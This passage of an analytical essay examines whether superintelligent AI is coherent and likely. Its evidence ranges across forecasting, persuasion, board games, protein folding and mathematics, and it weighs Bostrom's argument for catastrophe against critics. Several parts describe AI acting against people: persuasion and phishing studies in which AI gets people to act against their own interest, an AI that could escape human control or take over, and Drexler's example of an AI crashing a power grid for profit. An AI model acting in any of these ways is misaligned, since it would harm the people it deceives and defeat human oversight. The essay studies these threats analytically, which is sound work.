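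Speed can also make AI look more accurate than it is. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander thinks this is partly because AI can look for mistakes in hundreds of markets a week, while a person needs hours for each one. An AI that forecasts no better than a good human could make a fortune this way.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies only to accuracy because irreducible error doesn't limit how quickly or cheaply anyone can make a forecast. AI could therefore meet Bostrom's definition of speed superintelligence at forecasting even if their prediction were correct.

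Results from finance and economics are mixed. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, found that an AI's forecasts of company earnings beat analysts' estimates in 40 of 50 cases. However, companies usually earn more than analysts' published estimates, so a system could win most comparisons just by guessing slightly higher than the analysts. EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) reports a near tie, with average errors of 0.22 percentage points for the central bank's model and 0.21 for its economists.

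### What would refute the forecasting prediction

The best test would be a live tournament in which an AI and a team of trained humans forecast geopolitical events. The humans could talk to each other and use simple tools, such as a program that averages their forecasts, but the AI should not see the team's forecasts. To refute the prediction, the AI would have to win by a meaningful margin, preferably in more than one season.

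Narayanan and Kapoor don't quantify "meaningfully". A generous standard would be the gap between superforecasters and ordinary people, about six points on ForecastBench's index. If AI beat superforecasters by that much, it would score about 75, and it would be hard to deny that the prediction had failed. A smaller lead might also refute the prediction, particularly if it changed people's decisions.

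A large lead would be easy to detect. If scores varied as much as they did in spring, 99 questions would be enough to detect a five-point lead on Metaculus's measure, equivalent to an AI forecast of 73.6% against a Pro forecast of 70%. Detecting a one-point lead would take about 1,300 questions.

The main difficulty is getting enough geopolitical questions, since the tournaments also cover subjects such as car sales and the weather. In spring, the bots scored 3.47 on questions with numerical answers but −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, the usual form for questions about elections and wars. The samples were small, but the difference is a reason not to assume that a lead across all subjects would extend to politics. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) puts forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side, but it has expert forecasts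 for only six events, which is far too few.

In July 2026, Alexander expected to have a good idea within one year, and a decisive answer within two, about whether AI would go far beyond the best humans.

### Persuading people against their own interest

Irreducible error fits persuasion less well. A forecaster can fail because an event was random, but a persuader often fails because the other person has a good reason to refuse. Persuasion must have a limit too, since nobody could talk every stranger into handing over their savings. But there is no obvious reason to think the best human con artists are already close to it.

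To test the prediction, an experiment has to measure whether persuasion gets people to do things that are bad for them, not just whether it changes what they think. It also has to compare AI with trained human persuaders. Most experiments don't meet these conditions.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without this information, it had no clear advantage. The human debaters were ordinary participants, and the study measured persuasion by how much people agreed with a statement after the debate.

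*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could change the opinions of nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effects were around 10 points.

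These are large effects for a short conversation, but someone who changes their mind about a policy or a candidate hasn't necessarily acted against their own interest.

An experiment by Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues comes closer. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), people took a quiz that paid them for correct answers, while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to influence their choices. When trying to get them to choose a wrong answer, the AI succeeded about 46% of the time and the humans about 35%. People who believed the AI lost money, so this does test persuasion against self-interest. But the sums were small, and the human persuaders were untrained, although they could earn a bonus for succeeding. The quiz takers were also misled about a fact, as in many frauds, rather than persuaded to harm themselves knowingly.

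In a 2024 study, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues compared AI with human experts at phishing, which here means tricking people into clicking a link in an email. Emails that AI wrote and personalised without human help got 54% of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts, while generic phishing emails got 12%. This is the closest of these experiments to Narayanan and Kapoor's test, but it had only about 25 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. The AI models are also very old now.

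*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. "Already" is too strong for persuasion, because the prediction is compatible with AI beating ordinary people at a quiz and tying with experts at phishing. A better test would pit current AI against experienced salespeople or negotiators, with participants who could lose a substantial amount of their own money. Few ethics committees would allow that, so the clearest evidence may come from real frauds.

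The prediction could also be true but offer little protection. A human fraudster who calls 50 people a week and fools 2% of them has one victim a week. An AI that is half as persuasive but calls 10,000 people a week has 100.

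## What chess, Go, poker, Diplomacy, protein folding and mathematics show

The best AI forecasters have only matched the best human ones, but machines passed human level in chess almost thirty years ago and in several other fields since. "Superhuman" describes quite different achievements in these fields because the human comparison differs in each.

### Chess

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. It searched about 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules its programmers wrote with help from grandmasters.

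AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started with only the rules of the game. For each position, its neural network produced a list of promising moves and an estimate of who would win. A search then looked ahead along those moves. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself, and training adjusted the network to prefer the moves that the search had preferred and to predict results more accurately. Each improvement to the network also improved the search, which provided better moves for further training. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6, although it examined only about a thousandth as many positions per second.

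Chess ratings give a rough idea of the lead over humans. A player who is *D* points behind an opponent can expect to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>)

per game, where a draw counts as half. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and the best programs have ratings around 3,600. With a gap of 700 points, the human would score under 2%, or three or four draws in 100 games. The figure is only rough because programs get their ratings by playing each other.

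### The size of the lead in Go

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017. But once a program wins nearly every game, the results no longer show how far ahead it is. Handicap games can still measure the gap. In Go, the weaker player starts these games with extra stones on the board.

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games with a two-stone head start against KataGo, an open-source program that learns from self-play much as AlphaZero did. He lost the first game and won the other two, by 4½ and 11½ points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that most people in the Go world had thought even one win would be a good result for him. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), two stones are worth about 17 points, and Shin planned to protect that lead by giving KataGo as few chances as possible to complicate the game. He had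 five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns.

Under those conditions, KataGo's lead over the best human was roughly two stones, a smaller gap than "far beyond human" suggests. Three games are too few to establish the exact number, and KataGo would presumably have played better with more time.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check which moves KataGo's network favoured in any position. It won 97% of games when KataGo took 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any person. With 10 million steps per move, which take more than an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

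The attacking program gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply just one move before the capture.

The attacker is bad at Go. It beats KataGo but loses to most amateurs, whom KataGo beats. If we count each opponent as a separate task, KataGo does not dominate even an ordinary amateur, because the amateur beats the attacker and KataGo doesn't.

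People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on games that began with the attack under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The table shows how often a new or retrained attacker won.

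| Defence | KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2023) | 4,096 | 47% |
| More such practice (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice that included newer attacks (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

Each defence worked well against the attack KataGo had practised against but not against new ones. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the December 2023 attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much. The third defence, a different type of neural network, also lost to ring attacks, and *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that at least five other strong Go programs do too. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only itself may never explore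 strategies it doesn't habitually use.

These tests ended in 2024, and today's versions may be harder to beat. The result still matters for any definition that requires a machine to "outperform humans", because KataGo does so against normal opponents but not against every opponent. People also have blind spots, but a novice can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation, while KataGo kept losing to variations of it after extensive training.

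### Poker

Poker players can't see each other's cards, so a good strategy has to be partly random. If the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100, the opponent has to risk $100 for a chance at $200. Calling therefore breaks even on average if one bet in three is a bluff. A player who bluffs exactly that often gives the opponent nothing to exploit.

Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, calculated such frequencies for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It played a simplified form of the game against itself and made an action more likely whenever that action would have done better than the one it took. During a real hand, it worked out the remaining bets in finer detail. Overnight, it filled gaps in its strategy that its opponents had been probing. In January 2017, it beat four professionals over 120,000 hands by an average of 14.7 big blinds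 per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand).

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player poker. In 2019, it won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals. The standard error was 2.5, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 9.7, even after a statistical method removed much of the luck. This is decent evidence that Pluribus had an advantage, but the size of that advantage is very uncertain.

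In poker, "superhuman" describes a modest advantage. A superhuman program makes a small average profit over thousands of hands and can lose any one of them to a beginner. But poker also shows that skilled people can fall short of the best possible play even when results are very random, so randomness alone doesn't show that skilled forecasters have reached the limit of what is possible.

Poker programs are better protected than KataGo against strange play, because in a two-player game a perfectly balanced strategy can't lose on average to any opponent. Libratus only approximated such a strategy, and the guarantee disappears with six players. Wang and colleagues mention related methods as a possible way to make Go programs more robust, though the size of Go makes them hard to apply.

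### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Meta's Cicero, published in November 2022, combined a language model with a planning system in four steps:

1. It predicted each player's moves from the board and the messages so far, using a model trained on human games.
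2. It looked for moves that would score better than the predicted ones but were still close to how people play.
3. It gave the resulting plan, including the moves it wanted from its partner, to the language model, which wrote messages to fit the plan.
4. It filtered out messages that made no sense or didn't match the plan.

Cicero played 40 anonymous online games of Diplomacy against 82 people. It averaged 25.8% of the available points, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and finished in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game. This is strong play but not superhuman, because some of the people did better and the league was not a world championship. The score also doesn't separate tactics from negotiation, so a system with excellent tactics might have done just as well without persuading anyone.

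Diplomacy is harder to learn by self-play than chess because copies of a program can settle into ways of cooperating that no human partner would recognise. Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, therefore had to stay close to human habits. Its language model was very small by 2026 standards, and the result is weak evidence of how a current system would do.

### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts this shape from the protein's amino acid sequence. It compares the sequence with those of related proteins in other species, because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution are probably touching in the folded protein. A neural network trained on about 170,000 structures determined in laboratories then uses these comparisons to predict the position of every atom.

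In 2020, AlphaFold entered CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. The main score is the average of the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their positions in the laboratory structure (an ångström is about the width of a hydrogen atom). For example, percentages of 80, 92, 98 and 100 give a score of 92.5. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4, far above every other program's.

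None of AlphaFold's rivals in that result was a person predicting a protein's shape unaided. Beating such a person would be as unremarkable as a telescope outperforming the naked eye. People with software are a more interesting baseline. In 2011, players of the online puzzle game Foldit worked out the structure of a monkey virus enzyme, which scientists had failed to do for more than a decade. But Foldit players can work on only a few proteins at a time.

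The remaining comparison is with a laboratory, which may need months or years to determine one structure. AlphaFold's accuracy is measured against laboratory results, so it can at best tie with the laboratory, just as a medical AI scored against published diagnoses can at best tie with the doctors who made them. But AlphaFold is faster and cheaper. DeepMind has released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as the world's laboratories have worked out in half a century. "Superhuman" is a fair word for that output, but AlphaFold mostly outperformed an instrument and a slow procedure, and it learned to do so from that procedure's results.

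### Mathematics in 2026

In mathematics, the human baseline is the whole profession, which has had decades to work on its best-known problems. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* described AI's greatest mathematical successes as answers to questions posed by one man, Paul Erdős, though that soon changed.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. Of the 372 results, 63% are full solutions and 27% settle special cases. A typical result took about three hours of computing, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart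 have the same colour.

The most famous results concern the Riemann hypothesis. A certain function has infinitely many zeros in a vertical strip, and their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The hypothesis is that all of these zeros lie on the strip's centre line. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at each edge. OpenAI's model proved that the outer eighth on each side contains no zeros. According to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and internal Claude models proved the whole hypothesis on 20 November.

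To measure the whole wave, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, so the new rate is at least 70 times the earlier average. The earlier record for a single year was four.

Mentions measure a problem's fame, which is not the same as its difficulty or importance. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead has language models compare pairs of problems and judge which matters more. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI's release covered 90 of those 500. Having language models judge the importance of what language models have solved is a little circular. But the two lists were made very differently, and AI solved many problems on both that mathematicians had long cared about.

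djbinder found no support for some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

It is harder to say how original the proofs are. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), called the solutions to two very different problems "deeply creative" and noted that both rely on a trick from his own work. According to Leech and colleagues, the October paper on the Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Both examples are consistent with the abstraction barrier, but if the barrier exists, recombining human concepts can achieve much more than most mathematicians expected.

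### Solving and understanding

In September 2026, 25 Fields medalists, including Terence Tao, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that mathematicians really want understanding, for which a solution is only a proxy, and that companies harm the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

There is some evidence that AI can solve a mathematical problem without helping mathematicians understand the solution. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who tried to read the AI paper about one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but is sure that mathematicians who understood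 the ideas in all 372 solutions could do new things with them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave that to AI as well.

The medallists have a good argument against equating mathematics with a list of solved problems. The proofs are still superhuman, since mathematicians had been trying to solve these problems for decades and would have celebrated any human who did. But the argument shows that proving theorems and explaining them are separate tasks, and the results of 2026 are about proving. Researchers could test explaining by having some graduate students study a topic from an AI's account and others from a leading expert's, then seeing which group does better on new problems.

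### Ample room, or only clear feedback?

LeCun's chess example suggests that there is plenty of room above human level, and so do Go and mathematics. People have studied all three for centuries, with full-time professionals and great prestige for the best. The amount of room varies, from perhaps two stones in Go to a 70-fold increase in the rate of solving famous mathematical problems.

A more cautious inference is that machines surpass people only where feedback is easy to get and success is clear. The table compares the fields on both conditions.

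| Field | What the system learned from | What decides success |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Millions of games against itself | The rules |
| Poker | Games against itself | Winnings over many hands |
| Diplomacy | Human games and some self-play | Points won against people |
| Protein folding | About 170,000 laboratory structures | A match with the laboratory's structure |
| Mathematics | Human writing and problems with known answers | A valid proof |

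Diplomacy is the only one of these fields in which practice has to resemble play with real people, and the only one in which the system fell short of the best humans. Forecasting fits this pattern too, since its answers are clear but can take months to arrive. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI achievements also fits. It includes faster ways to multiply matrices, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language, and fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel. A computer can check most of this work by running it. The main exception is a system that proposes new uses for existing drugs, which must still be tested in a laboratory.

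Clear success matters so much because it makes an unreliable system useful. OpenAI's model got nowhere publishable on about nine in ten of its problems, a failure rate that would be disastrous in a surgeon. Failed proofs cost only computing time, though, and as djbinder points out, a theorem stays proved. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and a checker recognises a correct answer, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

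1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one correct solution. Without a checker to identify it, someone who picked one of the 300 answers at random would be right 1% of the time. The same model could look superhuman with a checker and useless without one.

However, mathematics is also the best evidence that a machine doesn't need clear feedback on a task to become superhuman at it, as long as it gets clear feedback on something similar enough. Only 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Left to Solve, a website where anyone can set an AI agent to work on open problems, lists 57,410 of them but has stated just 1,939 in Lean, or about 3%. The Riemann hypothesis also provided almost no feedback to learn from, since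 nobody could practise by proving it repeatedly. The models must have learned the skill on easier problems and applied it to much harder ones. Nobody knows whether proving theorems is similar enough to setting a hospital's budget or negotiating peace for the skill to transfer.

People also need a clear measure of success to notice that a machine is superhuman. Fields such as political strategy therefore have few known superhuman performances partly because they lack tests that could reveal one.

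## The charge of equivocation

An AI that proves famous theorems is superhuman at one kind of work. The argument for catastrophe is about AI that improves itself, overpowers everyone and has goals of its own. Some critics think that defenders of the argument argue from the first kind of AI to the second by changing what they mean by "intelligence".

### Three senses of "intelligence"

In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Fods12 (2018) accuses Bostrom of using the word "intelligence" in three senses. On Fods12's reading, when Bostrom defines superintelligence, he means the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that humans do. When he explains runaway growth, he means a single measurable quantity, much like IQ. When he defends the orthogonality thesis, he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends.

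Bostrom reasons that designing AI is one of the things humans do, so a superintelligence would do it better and could start a cycle of self-improvement. Fods12 objects that superiority at designing AI follows from the broad sense of "intelligence", but exponential growth makes sense only for a quantity. If we treat intelligence as a quantity, something like IQ, it is no longer clear that a very intelligent machine could design AI at all, because we can easily imagine one that does brilliantly on IQ tests but is useless at research.

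Fods12 argues that Bostrom's six superpowers require intelligence in the broad sense, because skill at planning doesn't by itself bring fluent conversation or scientific ability. But the broad sense covers the full range of human abilities, including pondering moral dilemmas, interpreting poetry and examining one's own desires. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips, and Fods12 finds it extraordinarily unlikely that a mind good at all this would remain convinced that only paperclips matter.

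The essay rates four outcomes under each sense:

| Outcome | Full range of human abilities | Single quantity | Skill at planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid takeoff | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All six superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

Every row contains a "likely", but in no column are all four outcomes likely. A reader can therefore find support for every step of Bostrom's argument only by moving between columns.

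The table is less damaging than it looks. An outcome can be likely even if the definition doesn't guarantee it. Nothing in the meaning of "doctor" implies owning a car, but most doctors in rich countries own one. The columns are also compatible, since one machine could have the full range of human abilities and be a superb planner. A defender can appeal to both features without equivocating, unless having one makes the other less likely. Fods12 argues for such a conflict only in the case of goals.

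### Growth without a single quantity

Several people replied to Fods12 in the comments. One called the single quantity a red herring, because an AI could make progress on several abilities at once. Another pointed out that abilities can reinforce each other, and that the mathematics of runaway growth works for several variables as well as for one.

Suppose *x* is an AI's skill at designing chips and *y* is its skill at writing software, and each improves at a rate that depends only on the other:

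d*x*/d*t* = 0.4*y* and d*y*/d*t* = 0.1*x*,

with time in years. Both skills soon grow exponentially at a rate of √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2, which means that they double about every three and a half years. Nothing in the equations stands for general intelligence. (The commenter thought that all the system's eigenvalues, which describe its basic patterns of growth and decay, had to be positive. One is enough. Here they are 0.2 and −0.2.)

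Fods12 accepted that this was possible but answered that Bostrom had not argued for it, and that abilities might also hold each other back. If we change 0.1 to −0.1 in the example, the two skills go up and down in cycles instead of growing. With dozens of abilities, nobody can predict the pattern without knowing how strongly each affects the others. So runaway growth doesn't require a single quantity, but predicting it requires evidence about those effects.

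Another commenter argued that an AI better than humans at every mental task would be better at improving any ability, including its ability to improve. Fods12 agreed that it would design AI better than we do. But getting better at something may not bring more skill at improving it, since becoming better at chess doesn't make anyone better at writing chess programs. An AI better than humans at AI research would make faster progress than we do, but that doesn't determine whether its progress would keep accelerating.

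### Intelligence and goals

Müller and Cannon focus on the conflict between broad abilities and absurd goals. They argue that a system would need general intelligence to escape human control, but that the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching given goals. Treating instrumental intelligence as part of general intelligence doesn't resolve the conflict, they argue, because the thesis would then hold only for that part.

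Their example is a chess program. Existing ones play far better than any human and threaten nobody, because they consider nothing except the board. A dangerous one would have to realise that it needs electricity, or that it could avoid defeat by killing its opponents. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine able to think this widely should stop before asking whether winning at chess is important. Their argument comes down to three steps:

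1. An AI can escape human control only if it can think about whatever is relevant to its situation.
2. An AI that can do this can also reflect on its goals.
3. An AI that can reflect on its goals would not keep just any goal.

Conclusion: An AI that can escape human control could not have just any goal.

Müller and Cannon defend step 3 by pointing out that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. But "sometimes" is too weak, because the orthogonality thesis says only that a highly intelligent mind *could* have almost any goal, and plenty of thoughtful people have kept terrible ones. Fods12's commenters mentioned high-functioning sociopaths and famous intellectuals with dangerous moral views. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a LessWrong discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, someone noted that Hitler and the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who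 proved Fermat's Last Theorem, pursued their very different goals for years.

Häggström presents his disagreement as being about the two kinds of intelligence. He can hardly think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he regards all intelligence as instrumental. But Müller and Cannon could give up their terminology and keep their three steps. Häggström grants step 2, because a superintelligence that couldn't reflect on its goals would lack an ability that humans have. He doesn't contest step 1 either, so his actual disagreement is with step 3.

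His reason is that an AI has to judge a possible new goal by some standard, and until it changes its goal, that standard is its current goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It will choose whichever goal would lead to more paperclips, which is nearly always the one it already has. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find, but offers 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The maximiser accepts only because it expects this to lead to more paperclips.

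On this view, the AI can fully understand ethics. Häggström imagines a Go-playing AI working out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and replying that it cares only about Go. One LessWrong commenter tried to make such a mind easier to imagine with a scenario in which you are certain that everyone you love is in a secret prison, that the people around you are unconscious simulations, and that the prisoners will go free only if White wins a particular game of Go. You would bribe Black to lose without hesitation. If somebody told you it was better to win honourably, you would understand them but ignore the advice.

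Häggström concedes that his reasoning is slightly circular, because he assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. He says he would be wrong only if there is an objectively correct morality, any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover it, and discovering it would make that mind act on it. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström is sceptical but thinks there is some chance that all three are true, which lowers the risk of catastrophe without removing it. Even if all three are true, we might not be safe, because the correct morality might favour replacing us with something happier.

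The assumption about stable goals is a weakness, because an AI need not have an explicit goal that it protects from change. But unstable goals are not necessarily safer. An AI that started with good intentions could reason its way to bad ones, and people who have reflected on ethics all their lives still go to war over ethical disagreements.

Müller and Cannon's criticism also leaves the conclusion about risk mostly intact. The orthogonality thesis covers almost any goal, while the argument for catastrophe requires only some goals that conflict with ours. Fods12 admits that a highly capable AI might have goals opposed to human values, as long as they weren't extremely narrow. An AI could be dangerous without a goal as narrow as making paperclips, for example if it thought humanity should stop farming animals or governing itself.

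### What a task-based definition leaves out

A defender could define superintelligence purely by performance at tasks, without referring to general or instrumental intelligence. Sceptics can reply that this makes the term coherent but removes most of what made it alarming. A system that outperforms humans at virtually everything need not grow without limit, gain a decisive strategic advantage or act as a single agent with its own plans.

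This three-part reply is reconstructed from several authors who disagree with each other. Fods12 doubts that growth follows from broad ability. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that self-improvement would remove outside limits on AI's power, but they also call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, so they never fully accept the definition. The part about agency comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by the engineer Eric Drexler, who thinks AI could improve very fast.

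Drexler describes a world in which AI does every task at a superintelligent level but no single AI does them all. He calls this "comprehensive AI services". A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a book. An excellent translation system might need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it only translates text.

People also want new services, so some systems build others as a service. If a hospital needs help scheduling operations, one system gathers requirements from the staff, another designs and trains a scheduler, and others look for faults in it. The finished scheduler doesn't learn while in use. A separate development system uses experience from many hospitals to produce the next version.

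AI research works the same way in Drexler's model, which treats intelligence as "a resource, not an entity" (*Framework for a Hypercapable World*). Specialised systems design chips, invent training methods and run tests, and each advance helps with the next. AI technology as a whole improves itself, possibly very quickly, without any individual system rewriting its own code.

The wording of a task-based definition matters because "for every task, some AI beats humans at it" doesn't imply "some AI beats humans at every task", just as a hotel with a key for every room might have no master key. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a kind of "intellect", which leaves unclear whether a large collection of separate services would qualify. If it does, a superintelligence may have no goals of its own. Otherwise, superhuman results on every task wouldn't prove that anyone had built one.

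Drexler accepts the orthogonality thesis and uses it to argue for safety. If any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, great intelligence can go with a small goal, such as translating one sentence well. Bostrom expects that AI systems with many different goals would try to gather resources and avoid being shut down, because both usually help achieve a goal, but neither helps a system whose goal will be complete in two seconds. Drexler acknowledges that a world full of AI services would still tend to gather resources, as economies do, but warns against treating this tendency as the will of a single agent.

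He also uses "supercapabilities" for abilities that are enormous by today's standards, whether or not rivals have them too. Unlike Bostrom's superpowers, they don't imply an advantage over anyone.

One consistent example shows that superiority at tasks doesn't logically imply a single agent, but it doesn't show that nobody will build one. Drexler says there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that the services would make unsafe agents easier to build. People may also want such agents. In his example, someone gives an AI access to the internet and tells it to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts. The AI could profit by betting against a company and then crashing a power grid.

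In *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted the AI of the time quite well, although he had not expected anything like language models. He also wrote that he had never meant to dismiss worries about agents, and that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily and perhaps unavoidably.

### Adding bridge premises

A defender can avoid equivocation by using Bostrom's definition throughout the argument for catastrophe and linking each step to the one before:

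1. People will build a superintelligence.
2. If they do, AI will improve AI fast enough to cause runaway growth.
3. If that happens, one AI, or whoever controls it, will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
4. Whoever gains this advantage may pursue goals that would be catastrophic for everyone else.

Conclusion: AI may cause a catastrophe that the rest of humanity cannot prevent.

Premises 2 and 3 are bridge premises. The argument is now valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. To conclude that the AI itself might take over, the defender must add that it acts as a single agent with lasting goals. The conclusion that people might use AI to take over doesn't need this premise, because a government could use Drexler's services to overpower its rivals.

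Müller and Cannon's dispute went the same way. In the LessWrong discussion, one of them restated the argument they had criticised in a valid form: if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goals, then humanity faces an existential risk; there is such a prospect; therefore, humanity faces the risk. Their remaining objection was that the second premise is doubtful, since a single system may not be able to have both properties.

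Stating the premises also shows how much difference equivocation can make. Suppose someone gives the four premises probabilities of 90%, 50%, 40% and 30%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. (These numbers are only for illustration.) The chance that all four are true is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 5.4%.

The defender could instead define superintelligence to include runaway growth and a decisive advantage. Premises 2 and 3 would then be true by definition, but the probability of premise 1 would fall to 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18%, and the final probability would still be 5.4%. Someone who equivocates uses the weaker definition's 90% for premise 1 but treats premises 2 and 3 as certain, which only the stronger definition justifies. This gives 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%, which is five times too high.

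### Evidence for the wrong claim

A careful definition at the start doesn't prevent this mistake, because a defender can still use evidence for the weak sense to support the strong one. AI's solutions to famous mathematical problems support premise 1, because they are good evidence that machines can surpass us at difficult mental work. But a defender equivocates by citing them to show that a machine able to overpower humanity is close, without saying anything about growth or rivals. Some evidence does support more than one premise. An AI that did AI research better than the best human teams would surpass us in a domain that matters and make premise 2 more plausible.

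*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* describes a similar switch in arguments about goals. Bostrom's reasoning shows that a highly intelligent AI with alien goals is possible in theory. People then treat this as a reason to think that hostile AI is likely, but that claim needs evidence about how developers train AI.

Critics can make the same mistake in the other direction. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence because there are outside bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI. Only bottlenecks to building, such as a shortage of chips, count against superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. An AI that outperformed everyone at everything would be a superintelligence even if regulators never allowed it to be deployed, although it might then have very little power.

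## Whether superhuman AI research ability leads to runaway growth

An AI could be better than any human at AI research and still make slow progress, because the remaining problems might be harder than any that people have solved. A defender of the argument for catastrophe therefore needs a separate reason to think that AI will improve AI fast enough to cause runaway growth.

### Good's argument

The oldest such reason comes from I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He then argues:

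1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.

Conclusion: An ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow.

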